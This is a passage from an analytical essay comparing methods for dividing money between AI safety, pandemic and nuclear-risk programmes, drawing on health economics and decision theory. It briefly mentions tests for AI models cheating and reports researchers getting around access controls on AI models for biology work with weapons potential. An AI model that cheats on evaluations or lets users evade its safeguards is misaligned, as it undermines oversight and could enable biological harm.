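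The Cancer Drugs Fund began in 2010–11 to pay for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed. It had no clear rules for admitting or dropping drugs, and its costs became unsustainable. *EMA and NICE Appraisal Processes for Cancer Drugs* cites research that found little survival benefit from the drugs it paid for. Since a reform in 2016, the fund has accepted a drug only if it has plausible potential to be cost-effective and more data could settle the main uncertainties about it. NICE and NHS England agree with the company what to measure, and a committee reviews the drug when data collection ends.

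Nearly every drug passes the review. *Don't Think Twice, It's All Right* (Kang and Cairns, 2022) found that 21 of the first 24 drugs to leave the reformed fund received permanent funding. *Bridging the Uncertainty* (Afsardeir, 2025) found that 23 of the 24 drugs reviewed between February 2022 and March 2025 were approved. The two periods overlap, so the totals cannot be added. Afsardeir, who works for a consultancy, also found that the companies' estimates of QALYs gained were about the same when drugs entered the fund as when they left.

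That could mean that the first estimates were sound, that committees find it hard to take away a drug patients already use, or that the fund admits drugs that would have passed anyway. It is not clear that the new data led to the approvals. Only five of the 24 drugs Afsardeir studied had no substantial uncertainty left. Trigg, Barnish and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Uncertainties and Data Collection Agreements*, examined 39 agreements and found that only 17 planned to collect data on every key uncertainty the committee had raised.

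The most common uncertainty was how long patients would live, and longer follow-up of the original trials did most to reduce it. NHS records of patients who received the drugs helped much less, because those patients were not randomly assigned to treatments and the follow-up was often short. NICE's research team reports that committees rarely see an economic model updated with these records, even when an update may have been feasible.

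The process is also slow. Kang and Cairns found an average of about 36 months between the two decisions, and Afsardeir found a median of 43.6 months from entry to permanent funding. Fewer drugs now enter the fund than in its peak years of 2017 to 2019. *Trends In Uncertainties And Outcomes Following An Assessment Of Cancer Topic Suitability* (Paul, Wakefield and colleagues, 2025) links the decline to more flexible price deals, which let the NHS accept some uncertainty in return for a discount.

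### Which catastrophe programmes could work this way

A programme suits managed access if the funder can get useful evidence within a few years and can stop paying. The table sorts some of the programmes discussed so far.

| Programme | Evidence that could arrive in two to five years | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Testing sewage for new pathogens in a few cities | How many days earlier it detects ordinary outbreaks than clinics do | Whether it would detect an engineered virus in time |
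| Factories that can switch to a new vaccine | Time from a genetic sequence to a finished batch, measured in drills | How the factories would cope in a real pandemic |
| Resilient foods | Cost per meal, and how fast a pilot plant can expand | Whether trade and government would survive a nuclear war |
| Tests for cheating by AI models | Whether models with low scores cause fewer incidents in real use | Whether fewer incidents mean a lower chance of catastrophe |
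| Treaties and crisis hotlines | Inspections completed, calls answered | Whether they prevented a war |

Pandemic programmes fit best, because ordinary outbreaks happen every year and test the same equipment. A pilot of sewage monitoring could have a control group if the funder chose the first cities by lottery. Even a pilot too small to catch a new virus in time could show whether the laboratories work and what they cost.

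Nuclear programmes fit worst. If the annual risk of nuclear war is 0.35% and a treaty cuts it by a fifth, to 0.28%, the chance of five years without a war rises from 98.3% to 98.6%. The funder would therefore learn almost nothing about the treaty's effect from five years of peace. Waiting 50 years wouldn't help much, because the chances would still be 84% without the treaty and 87% with it.

There are plenty of data on AI safety, as the study of 8,600 coding sessions showed, but models change so quickly that a review that took 43.6 months would describe ones few people still used. A funder would need reviews every few months, each checking whether methods that worked on the last generation of models still worked on the next. Such reviews could not measure the rate at which money reduces the risk of catastrophe, but they might change the probabilities given to the possible rates. If safety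 methods repeatedly failed on newer models, the lowest rate in the $10 billion example would become more likely, and that is the possibility most worth knowing about.

The funder would also have to be willing to act on bad results, and the Cancer Drugs Fund's record gives little reason to assume that payers are. As a precaution, the funder could write down before the first payment which result would end the funding. For the sewage pilot, that might be a failure to detect influenza at least a week before clinics did in two winters out of three.

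## Deep uncertainty: when the probabilities themselves are in dispute

The $10 billion example produced an average only because the funder treated the three rates for AI as equally likely. Often the people involved in a decision won't agree on any probabilities. In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the name deep uncertainty for situations in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put in it. RAND's definition also covers disputes about how to value the outcomes, such as the dispute over people who do not yet exist.

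Ordinary uncertainty about a parameter is much easier to handle. The hypothetical drug might yield 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 QALYs, but everyone accepts that the true value lies in that range, and a larger trial would narrow it.

Health systems also face deep uncertainty. In 1996 British doctors reported a new fatal brain disease, variant CJD, which people caught from cattle with "mad cow disease". Millions had eaten the beef, and nobody knew how long the infection could lie dormant. In 2000 epidemiologists led by Azra Ghani calculated that the deaths so far were consistent with anything from 63 to 136,000 cases. The high figure required an average incubation period of more than 60 years, which no one could rule out because the disease had been known for only four. Britain had already begun to filter white blood cells out of all donated blood in case they carried the infection, without a usable estimate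 of how many lives this would save. The disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

The clearest dispute over AI risk is between the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned forecasters, who put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and its sceptical ones, who put it at 0.12%. Both sides had read the same evidence. They disagreed about how AI systems will behave once they are far more capable than people, and no trial can settle that in advance.

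### What an average over experts hides

A funder could average the two sides' estimates. The ordinary mean is 10%, while the geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for numbers that differ by large factors, is 1.5%. The choice between these two reasonable methods changes the estimated risk more than sixfold, and neither result is close to what either side believes.

Suppose a $1 billion programme would remove a tenth of the risk from AI. That is 200 basis points if the concerned side is right and 1.2 if the sceptics are, or about 100 on average. A pandemic programme at the same price would remove 10. The AI programme is therefore twenty times better on one model and about eight times worse on the other. A funder who sees only the average, which makes AI look ten times better, cannot tell that the decision depends entirely on which model is right.

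Averaging is still correct for someone who actually gives each side a 50% chance, but 50% has no better support than 20% or 80%.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Extreme outcomes can also make averages unusable. The best-known result of this kind is the dismal theorem, which the economist Martin Weitzman proved in a 2009 paper about climate change. He asked how much people should give up today to secure one extra unit of consumption in an uncertain future.

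Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and let y be its logarithm. Economists commonly assume that an extra unit is worth C to the power −η, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a unit is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 100 times as much to someone who has lost nine tenths of it. The most that people should pay today is then

β × E[C^(−η)] = β × E[e^(−ηy)]

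where β discounts the future and E is the average over everything that might happen.

If y follows a bell curve with a known spread, this average is finite. Weitzman assumed that people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of past observations, and that they begin without ruling out any spread, however large. Their probabilities for y then follow a Student t-distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has much fatter tails. With 11 observations, a loss of ten standard deviations has a chance of about one in a million, compared with roughly one in 10²³ on the bell curve. As losses grow, their probability shrinks only as a power of y, while e^(−ηy) grows exponentially. The product of the two grows without limit, so the average is infinite, and people should pay any price for the extra unit.

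The theorem therefore holds only if utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero and the tail stays fat all the way down. Weitzman knew that nobody would pay an infinite price, so he made the price finite by putting a lower limit on consumption, linked to the value of a statistical life. But the price rises without bound as that limit falls toward zero, and he concluded that cost-benefit analysis of catastrophes may depend mostly on how the analyst treats the extremes.

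William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his economic models of climate change, replied that the assumptions were too special to support a general conclusion. The infinity disappears if the tail is thinner or the loss has a maximum. The utility function also implies that people would give up nearly everything to avoid a tiny chance of zero consumption, yet they accept small risks of death when they cross roads and drive cars. And the argument would apply equally to asteroids, new biotechnologies and hostile robots, which would justify unlimited spending on each and give no way to divide a budget between them.

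Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions, but Weitzman's point about sensitivity holds even without his utility function. On Clauset's curve for wars, the probability falls so slowly as deaths rise that expected deaths are infinite unless the analyst sets a maximum. Raising that maximum from 80 million to 8 billion multiplies expected deaths by about nine. The influenza curve falls fast enough that expected deaths are finite without a maximum. The world's population is a natural maximum for every risk if only people now alive count, but the analyst has to choose one if future people count too.

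### Fanaticism

Expected value has a related problem that does not depend on infinities. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it would give up any certain benefit for any chance, however small, of a large enough one. Expected value with no limit on the size of a benefit is fanatical. It would rank a guessed one-in-a-million chance of saving trillions of future lives above a vaccine that is sure to save thousands.

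Rejecting fanaticism has a consequence that is hard to accept. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, imagine someone who is sure of one good year of life and is offered a 99.9% chance of ten years instead. Most people would accept. The next offer again cuts the probability by a thousandth and makes the life ten times as long, so it looks just as attractive. After 10,000 such swaps, the person has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of an unimaginably long life and will otherwise die at once. To avoid this, they have to refuse one of the swaps, which means that at some point no increase in the prize could compensate for a tiny loss of probability. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson thinks that accepting fanaticism is less bad than rejecting it.

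A common proposal is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a million. This works badly for funders because the result depends on how they group their grants. If $1 billion reduces extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points), a $1 million grant has a one in ten million chance of preventing extinction. A foundation would ignore all thousand such grants if it judged them one at a time, but count them all if it approved them as a single programme.

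Most estimates of the probabilities of the catastrophes themselves are not tiny. Even the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 0.38%. The reasoning becomes fanatical when an analyst multiplies these probabilities by 10¹⁶ future life-years, most of which depend on a long future that may be very unlikely.

### Cluelessness

Actions also have effects far into the future that no one can foresee. Helping an old man across the road delays a driver, which may change when the driver's children are conceived and so who they are, and their descendants could include a tyrant or a great doctor. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. Nothing suggests that helping is more likely to produce the tyrant than not helping, so the unknown effects cancel out.

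Greaves worries about the complex kind, in which there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no sensible way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that distributes malaria nets. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, which may help or harm later generations, with serious arguments on each side. An orthodox statistician would reply that everyone has some best guess and should act on it. Greaves answers that guesses of 51% and 49% would be equally arbitrary here, although they lead to opposite decisions.

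Much of the spending on catastrophes is open to the same doubt. Safety research might make AI safer, but it might also speed up AI development, and missile defence might provoke a launch instead of stopping one. Cluelessness is still no reason to prefer health care, since the example is itself a malaria charity. A funder who ignores the distant effects of arms control because they are unknowable would also have to ignore those of hospitals and bed nets, and then compare the effects that remain.

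### Robust decision making

Lempert and his colleagues proposed a way to plan without agreed probabilities. Analysts usually predict what will happen and then choose the best plan for it. Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails. The steps are:

1. The people affected agree on what would count as failure.
2. A computer runs the plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without attaching a probability to any of them.
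3. A search program finds the few conditions that the failures have in common.
4. The analysts change the plan to cope with those conditions, often by adding a signal to watch for and a response to it, and run everything again.

RAND used the method with a water agency east of Los Angeles, whose managers disagreed about how far climate change would reduce rainfall. The agency's existing plan became too expensive mainly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut the supply of imported water, and less rain soaked into the ground. The managers did not need to agree on how likely that combination was to see that they should act early on water efficiency and monitor the rest.

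The same test can be applied to the hypothetical $10 billion, which the funder divides between AI, pandemics and nuclear war. A split fails if it removes less than 90% of the risk that the best split would have removed. The split designed for the middle rate gives AI $3.7 billion, and it passes at all three rates and at higher ones. It fails only if AI's rate is below about 0.024 per billion dollars, just under the lowest of the three. The funder can now ask advisers whether AI spending works at less than half the middle rate, which is a narrower question than how fast it works.

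The best split gives pandemic programmes at least $3.3 billion at all three rates, so the advisers already agree on that much. The funder can spend it at once while they debate the rest.

The 90% is a choice, like any definition of failure. A larger obstacle is that the second step requires a computer model. Hydrologists have one for a river basin, but experts on advanced AI cannot yet list the ways it could go wrong, and a plan cannot be tested against a future the model leaves out.

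### Minimax regret

Regret is how much less a choice achieves than the best choice would have, given how things turned out. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, uses no probabilities and picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The table shows the regret of three ways to split the $10 billion, in basis points of risk that the funder fails to remove.

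| Split: AI / pandemics / nuclear war ($ billion) | Regret if AI's rate is 0.025 | Regret if it is 0.05 | Regret if it is 0.1 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 5.6 / 4.4 | 0 | 3.3 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 3.7 / 4.4 / 1.9 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 6.7 / 3.3 / 0 | 11.8 | 2.1 | 0 | 11.8 |

The worst regrets are about 0.22, 0.05 and 0.12 percentage points, so the middle split is best under this rule. Among all possible splits, the one with the smallest worst regret, 0.045 percentage points, gives AI $3.6 billion. That is slightly less than in the middle split, and less than the $4.2 billion that AI got when the funder treated the three rates as equally likely.

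Maximin, an older and more pessimistic rule, compares options by their worst result instead of their worst regret. It gives AI nothing, because the split without AI removes 51.5 basis points whatever AI's rate is, while every other split removes less if the rate is low. The result would be the same however much AI might achieve at a higher rate.

Regret reflects the higher rates, but it depends heavily on which scenarios are included. The next table adds one scenario at a time to the original three.

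| Scenarios | Money for AI under minimax regret | Worst regret (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| The three rates | $3.6 billion | 4.5 |
| The three rates, and one in which money for AI achieves nothing | $2.4 billion | 8.5 |
| The three rates, and one in which money can remove an AI risk of 10% instead of 1%, at the middle rate | $9.0 billion | 22.2 |

The 10% risk is Ord's estimate for AI, so it is not outlandish. Adding a scenario with that risk removes nearly all the funding for pandemics and all of it for nuclear war. The result would be the same if the funder gave the scenario one chance in a thousand, because minimax regret ignores probability. Under expected value, adding the scenario at those odds would raise the return on the first dollar for AI by less than 1%. Under minimax regret, the dispute is therefore about which scenarios belong on the list rather than how likely each one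 is, and anyone who can add a scenario can redirect billions of dollars.

The funder's choice under this rule can also reverse when a new option appears, even if the funder doesn't take that option. Suppose programme A removes 9 basis points in one future and 2 in another, while B removes 4 and 6. A's worst regret is 4 and B's is 5, so the funder chooses A. If programme C becomes available and removes nothing in the first future and 10 in the second, the worst regrets become 8 for A, 5 for B and 9 for C. The funder then switches from A to B, although the effects of A and B haven't changed.

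### Sets of probabilities

A funder can use a range of probabilities instead of one exact figure or none. Suppose advisers' estimates of the chance of AI's lowest rate run from 20% to 60%, and each adviser divides the remaining probability equally between the other two rates. For every adviser, the middle split then has the highest expected value of the three in the regret table, so they can agree on how to divide the money while disagreeing about the probability.

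An adviser who gives the lowest rate a probability below 12% should choose the AI-heavy split, and one who gives it more than 68% should give AI nothing. If the advisers' estimates range more widely, from 10% to 80%, they no longer agree, and a rule that requires unanimity gives no result. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler suggested in 1989 that a cautious person would judge each option by the least favourable probability in the set. Judging the options at 80% means giving AI no money.

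This approach seems the most useful of the alternatives for a committee. It shows how far people's estimates can differ before the disagreement matters, and it keeps a remote scenario from dominating the decision as long as everyone gives it a small probability. It doesn't help a group like the concerned and sceptical forecasters, whose estimates are more than a hundredfold apart.

### Rethink Priorities' test of risk aversion

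A funder might also accept the probabilities and still be averse to risk. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, an American research charity, tested how projects against existential risk fare under different attitudes to risk. It gave equal weight to everyone who will live in the next 120 to 180 years and counted no one later, so the results do not depend on the distant future.

The analysis describes twelve imaginary projects costing $100 million each. They differ in the chance of having any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the size of the harm if it is bad, and the basis points removed per billion dollars if it is good. The alternatives are malaria nets and some animal welfare programmes. The table shows four of the projects, and its second-last column gives the average result for a risk-neutral funder.

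| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance that the effect is good | Expected basis points removed per $1 billion | DALYs averted per $1,000 | Value if the funder is slightly averse to making no difference or doing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.2 | 13 | Negative |
| Scenario 4 | 90% | 90% | 1.6 | 188 | Positive |
| Scenario 8 | 90% | 55% | 3.5 | 422 | Negative |
| Scenario 7 | 90% | 90% | 7.2 | 844 | Positive |
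| Malaria nets | – | – | – | 19 | Positive |

For a risk-neutral funder, a project that removes more than 1.5 basis points per billion dollars is at least ten times as good as nets. Rethink Priorities offers that figure as a benchmark, not as an estimate of what the money buys. The nets fall between the two weakest projects, so the break-even point is a little above 0.2 basis points per billion. On this scale, Shulman and Thornley's package, at 0.025 to 0.125, would be worse than nets, while Denkenberger and colleagues' estimate of 18 for AI safety researchers would make funding them far better.

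Risk aversion changes the order. Scenario 8 is more than twice as good as scenario 4 on average, but it has a 45% chance of raising the risk if it does anything. When it backfires, the harm is about a third as large as the benefit would have been. A funder who weighted harm three and a half times as heavily as benefit would already rate scenario 8 as worse than doing nothing, while scenario 4 would survive a weight of 25. (These weights are simplified arithmetic. Rethink Priorities' own models also penalise a project for making no difference, which is by far the likeliest result of any single project against extinction.)

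The verdict also depends on what the funder is averse to. A funder who counts only actual differences gives no value to a project that lowers the risk unless it prevents a catastrophe. Another funder might value lowering the probability itself, and be averse only to being wrong about the direction or size of the change. For that funder, projects that are very likely to lower risk keep most of their value, though only a few of the plausible ones remain ten times better than bed nets. A funder who mainly wants to avoid the worst states of the world should lean towards preventing catastrophes, since extinction is among the worst.

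The analysis does not label its twelve projects as AI, pandemic or nuclear, so it cannot be used to rank those fields. But it suggests that a funder with even a mild aversion to doing harm needs to know how likely each programme is to backfire. By that measure, sewage monitoring looks safer than missile defence, or than AI research that also speeds up the technology.

### The Cross-Cause Fund and Donor Compass

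Rethink Priorities went further in May 2026, when it opened a fund that uses a model to split donations between causes. The launch announcement lists three funds for animal welfare, two for global health, and three for catastrophic risks: Longview Philanthropy's funds for AI and for nuclear weapons policy, and Sentinel Bio for biosecurity. One calculation now covers all three risks, along with malaria nets and hen welfare.

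As Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains, the model first simulates each fund's results thousands or millions of times, in units such as human life-years or years of chicken suffering averted. It then scores every fund from the standpoint of several worldviews. A worldview is a bundle of answers to disputed questions:

- how much a year of an animal's suffering matters compared with a human's, and how likely it is that the animal matters at all
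- how much to count effects in each of six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away
- how to treat risk, for example by giving less weight to simulated results in the top 2.5%, which also guards against the optimiser's curse

Rethink Priorities assigns each worldview a credence, a number for how plausible it finds that worldview. The model then allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as it receives more money.

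Combining the worldviews could bring fanaticism back. Suppose two worldviews have equal credence. Under one, a dollar for AI safety scores a million because of the far future, and a dollar for nets scores 1. Under the other, they score 0 and 1 respectively. Averaging the scores sends all the money to AI safety. Nash bargaining, which picks the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, gives about half to AI safety and half to nets, even if the million were far larger. The model uses six methods of combining worldviews, down from nine at launch, and averages their splits, again weighted by credence.

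The May 2026 split gave 46% to animal welfare and divided the rest between global health and catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* defends the large share for animals by citing their numbers, the low cost of helping each one, and the relative ease of observing the results. It says AI does not get everything because many AI projects are speculative and even a little aversion to risk favours spreading the money. The sums are still small, with a little over $700,000 distributed in the first round, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round*.

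A reader of the Rethink Priorities announcement asked why the score of every fund outside AI safety had been cut by 40%. The cut was meant to allow for AI making other work pointless. Marcus Davis, who heads the charity, replied that he had chosen the figure by informally asking several people and using his own judgement. He added that a 90% cut would move little additional money to AI and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks, because the cut also applied to biosecurity and nuclear work. The current version uses a separate multiplier for each fund.

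Another reader noticed that the long-term future could outweigh everything else. Laura Duffy, a researcher at the charity, agreed that putting any weight meaningfully above zero on effects more than 500 years away gives the catastrophic-risk funds very large scores. Five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the credence, therefore ignore anything more than a century away, on the grounds that we cannot predict our effects that far ahead. The others assume that humanity is passing through a dangerous period that will end, which Thorstad disputes. Duffy said that allowing for other patterns of risk would be an improvement.

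Nick Laing, a third reader, objected that the project involved perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions and that the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Davis answered that no organisation in the field is unbiased and that publishing the assumptions lets critics point to the ones they reject. His defence is fair, but a full sensitivity analysis, which the charity has promised but not yet published, would strengthen it. The charity has also received grants from Longview, which runs two of the three catastrophic-risk funds, though it says it analyses every fund independently and plays no direct role in Longview's grant decisions. In *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, Davis calls the work incomplete and probably wrong in ways his team has yet to find.

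The model ranks AI against pandemics and nuclear war in the sense that each fund gets its own share. But Rethink Priorities says on its *Cross-Cause Fund* page that it is less confident in this part of the split than in the rest, because this part depends on highly uncertain assumptions about how much existential risk each area poses. Its methodology says that small changes in how the total extinction risk is divided among the three can move a large part of the money. The model therefore takes as inputs the probabilities on which the concerned forecasters and the sceptics disagree, and its ranking largely reproduces them.

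Donors who disagree can run the model themselves with a free online tool, Donor Compass, although Rethink Priorities' *Donor Compass* page recommends the default split for most people. A short quiz covers the main moral questions, and an advanced mode lets donors adjust the worldviews and the methods for combining them. Neither lets them change how extinction risk is divided between AI, pandemics and nuclear war. A donor who thinks nuclear war is twice as dangerous as Rethink Priorities does could only approximate that view, by doubling the nuclear fund's multiplier for the effects of AI.

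## Risks that affect one another

WHO-CHOICE can rank 479 interventions in one list because it treats each one as small and its value as independent of the others. A higher tobacco tax saves about as many lives whether or not the health ministry also buys measles vaccine, and neither makes the country noticeably poorer. A funder who ranks AI safety, pandemic preparedness, arms control and diplomacy in one list makes the same assumptions. They can fail because preventing catastrophes may take a large share of national income, because humanity can only go extinct once, and because one catastrophe can cause another.

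### When prevention takes a large share of income

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) starts with two catastrophes that are certain to happen on the same future date unless society pays to stop them. Each would halve consumption, so both together would cut it to a quarter. The example covers only today, when consumption is 1, and that future date. It measures how badly off people are at each date by 1 ÷ consumption, which corresponds to a risk aversion (η) of 2. The total over the two dates is 1 + 4 = 5 if both catastrophes happen, 1 + 2 = 3 if society averts one, and 1 + 1 = 2 if it averts both.

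If society gives up a fraction w of its consumption at both dates, the total is divided by 1 − w. People would therefore pay up to 40% of their consumption to avert one catastrophe, because 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5, and up to 60% to avert both, because 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5. The 60% is less than the sum of the two separate figures, which is 80%. If there had been only one catastrophe, they would have paid up to 33% to avert it. The second threat raises that to 40% because a further loss hurts people more when they expect to be poorer.

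Suppose that averting either one costs 35% of consumption. Each passes a cost-benefit test, since 40% is more than 35%. But the total is 4.62 if society pays to avert one and 4.73 if it pays to avert both, so it should avert exactly one. The first payment makes people poorer, so giving up another 35% hurts them more.

The full model lets catastrophes strike at random and more than once, and treats the cost of averting each as a permanent tax on consumption. If w is the most that society would pay to avert a catastrophe and τ is the actual cost, both as shares of consumption, then

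B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

measure the benefit and the cost by their effect on people's welfare. Society should choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s)

Martin and Pindyck summarise the rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". In one of their examples, averting a large catastrophe has a benefit (B) of 1 and a cost (K) of 0.5, and averting each of two smaller ones has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25.

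| Catastrophes averted | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One smaller | 1.28 |
| The large one | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The large one and one smaller | 1.39 |
| The two smaller ones | 1.41 |

The best choice leaves out the large catastrophe, even though it ranks first on its own. A funder who started there would add a smaller catastrophe and then stop at 1.39.

Small catastrophes cause the same problem if there are enough of them. If averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should avert 17 of them when η is 2 but only 6 when η is 4, even if it faces hundreds.

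### Seven catastrophes, two answers

To illustrate the rule, Martin and Pindyck apply it to seven catastrophes. They convert deaths into lost consumption by valuing a statistical life at six times lifetime consumption, so a pandemic that kills 3.5% of people counts as a 17.5% fall in consumption. The table gives costs and values as the share of consumption given up permanently.

| Catastrophe | Events per century | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting it | Most society would pay if η = 2 | Avert it? | Most society would pay if η = 4 | Avert it? |
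|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | 2 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate | 0.4 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

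Averting any one of the seven catastrophes on its own is worth more than it costs at both levels of risk aversion, yet society should not avert all seven at either level. When risk aversion (η) rises to 4, a climate catastrophe joins the set that society should avert because it is rare but severe, and bioterrorism leaves because it is more frequent but mild. At that level, the amounts society would pay to avert each catastrophe alone add up to 91% of consumption, but it would pay only 44% to avert all seven.

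Many of the inputs are guesses. The rate for nuclear terrorism, for example, is the average of two estimates, 7% and 0.5% a year. At η = 4, averting storms would belong in the set if it cost 1.9% of consumption instead of 2%.

A simpler method would have given the same answers. Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes*, also list what society would pay to avert each catastrophe if the other six did not exist. At η = 4, averting bioterrorism is worth 1.8% without the other threats, rather than 7.9% with them. A funder who compared these lower values with the costs would choose exactly the sets in the table, at both levels of risk aversion. The other threats make each programme more valuable, but the programmes against those threats remove most of that extra value. A funder who counted the other threats but ignored the programmes against them would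 wrongly choose to avert all seven.

Of the four risks compared here, the table includes only pandemics. AI and great-power war are missing, and Martin and Pindyck left out nuclear war because they considered it much less likely than the seven risks in the table. A funder therefore cannot use the table to choose between AI safety and arms control.

Later work separates deaths from lost income. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, estimate that society should be willing to give up more than 10% of consumption to avert future pandemics, partly because it also faces economic disasters. Their 2017 example compares a pandemic that kills 5% of people with nuclear terrorism that mainly damages the economy. Averting either one costs 5% of consumption. At η = 4, society should avert both if a life is worth seven times lifetime consumption, but only nuclear terrorism if it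 is worth three times. The value of a statistical life therefore affects which catastrophes society should prevent, as well as how much it should spend.

These effects are negligible at the scale of most real budgets. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.13% of American income a year. In Martin and Pindyck's model, B is proportional to the share of the risk removed, so a programme that removed a hundredth of the pandemic risk would raise the threshold for every other programme by only about 0.2% at η = 2. A funder dividing $10 billion can ignore this, but a government that acted on Jones's average of 8% of income could not, because that spending would make its citizens poorer and every other programme harder to afford.

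### Extinction can happen only once

Extinction risks usually interact the other way, so preventing one makes it more worthwhile to prevent another. Suppose humanity faces two independent risks, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone this century. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Removing either risk raises it to 90%, a gain of 9 points, and then removing the other raises it to 100%, a gain of 10.

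The same multiplication favours reducing the larger risk. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give an extreme case with a 4% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) instead of 3.2% (4% × 80%). If each dollar adds a fixed amount to the chance of surviving a risk, the best plan is to divide each risk's survival chance by the amount a dollar adds, then spend on the risk with the lowest ratio until that ratio reaches the next lowest.

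Elga and his co-authors then asked 783 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between three such risks. Participants correctly gave more to risks that money could reduce more, but they put too little weight on how likely humanity was to survive each one. They also spread the money too evenly.

The risks in the experiment were much larger than most estimates of the real ones. A reader pointed out that when every risk is below 10%, a funder can just add up the reductions, and Elga (2025) agreed that the difference is then modest. If there is a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small increase in the first chance is worth only 10% more than the same increase in the second. In the invented $10 billion example, if all three catastrophes meant extinction, the correction would move only about $40 million to AI.

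This interaction matters more to people who think AI is very dangerous. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of ending humanity should value preventing extinction by a virus a fifth less than if there were no AI risk, because there is a 20% chance that the people saved would be killed by AI anyway. With Gan's assumed 75%, the value falls by three quarters. A pandemic programme still keeps the value of any lives it saves from ordinary outbreaks in the meantime.

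Health economists call a version of this problem competing risks. Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997) argue in *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* that parents have little reason to pay to protect a child from one disease if another is likely to kill the child first. A tetanus vaccine gives them more reason to pay for food and clean water, so it can also reduce deaths from diseases it does not target. Using data from the United Nations' childhood immunisation programme, they find evidence of such spillovers to causes of death biologically unrelated to the vaccines. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) conclude in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* that evaluations limited to the target disease may significantly understate what a programme achieves.

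Longer lives also make further progress more valuable, because someone cured of heart disease has more years to lose to cancer. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2005) estimates that the fall in American death rates since 1970 raised the value of further progress by about 18%. *The Value of Healthy Longevity and Increasing Returns to Tackling Ageing* (Ashwin, Ellison and Scott, 2025) finds that each further reduction in diseases of ageing is worth more than the last, but for other groups of diseases the value stays constant or falls slightly. Chang shows that in theory some health investments can be substitutes for each other.

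Extinction risks of a few per cent are more like the other diseases, because humanity is likely to survive each one whatever a funder does. None of this applies to catastrophes that leave most people alive. For example, preventing a pandemic that would kill a tenth of humanity barely changes the number of people arms control could save.

### AI as a cause of other catastrophes

AI could also change the probability of a pandemic or a nuclear war. The Federation of American Scientists ran an 18-month project with the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk. The project concluded that AI changes how fast existing nuclear, biological, cyber and military dangers develop, how large they are and how they interact (*AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk*, 2026).

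Biology has the clearest examples. Tabarrok (2026), in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, compares a laboratory worker who uses AI to someone repairing a washing machine with a tutor beside them instead of only a manual. He cites a threat report in which Anthropic documented five cases of researchers using its models for work that could support biological weapons. The cases included virus research with military links and plans to work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Some of the users got around access controls and hid sensitive parts of their research. Nobody outside knows whether any of them wanted a weapon, and five cases are weak evidence of how common such use is, as Tabarrok acknowledges. He adds that AI can speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, but doubts that the institutions that must test and distribute them will keep pace.

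AI's effect on nuclear risk is harder to judge. Software that analysed warning data could catch false alarms like those of the Cold War, but it could also produce its own and leave leaders less time to question them. If AI helped one state to find another's missile submarines, the second state might fear losing its ability to retaliate. The main objection to missile defence is that it creates the same fear.

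### Races between states

Rivalry between great powers makes nuclear war more likely, and it can also increase the dangers from biology and AI. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty that bans biological weapons, then secretly expanded its weapons programme. States might also deploy dangerous AI systems early so that a rival does not deploy them first.

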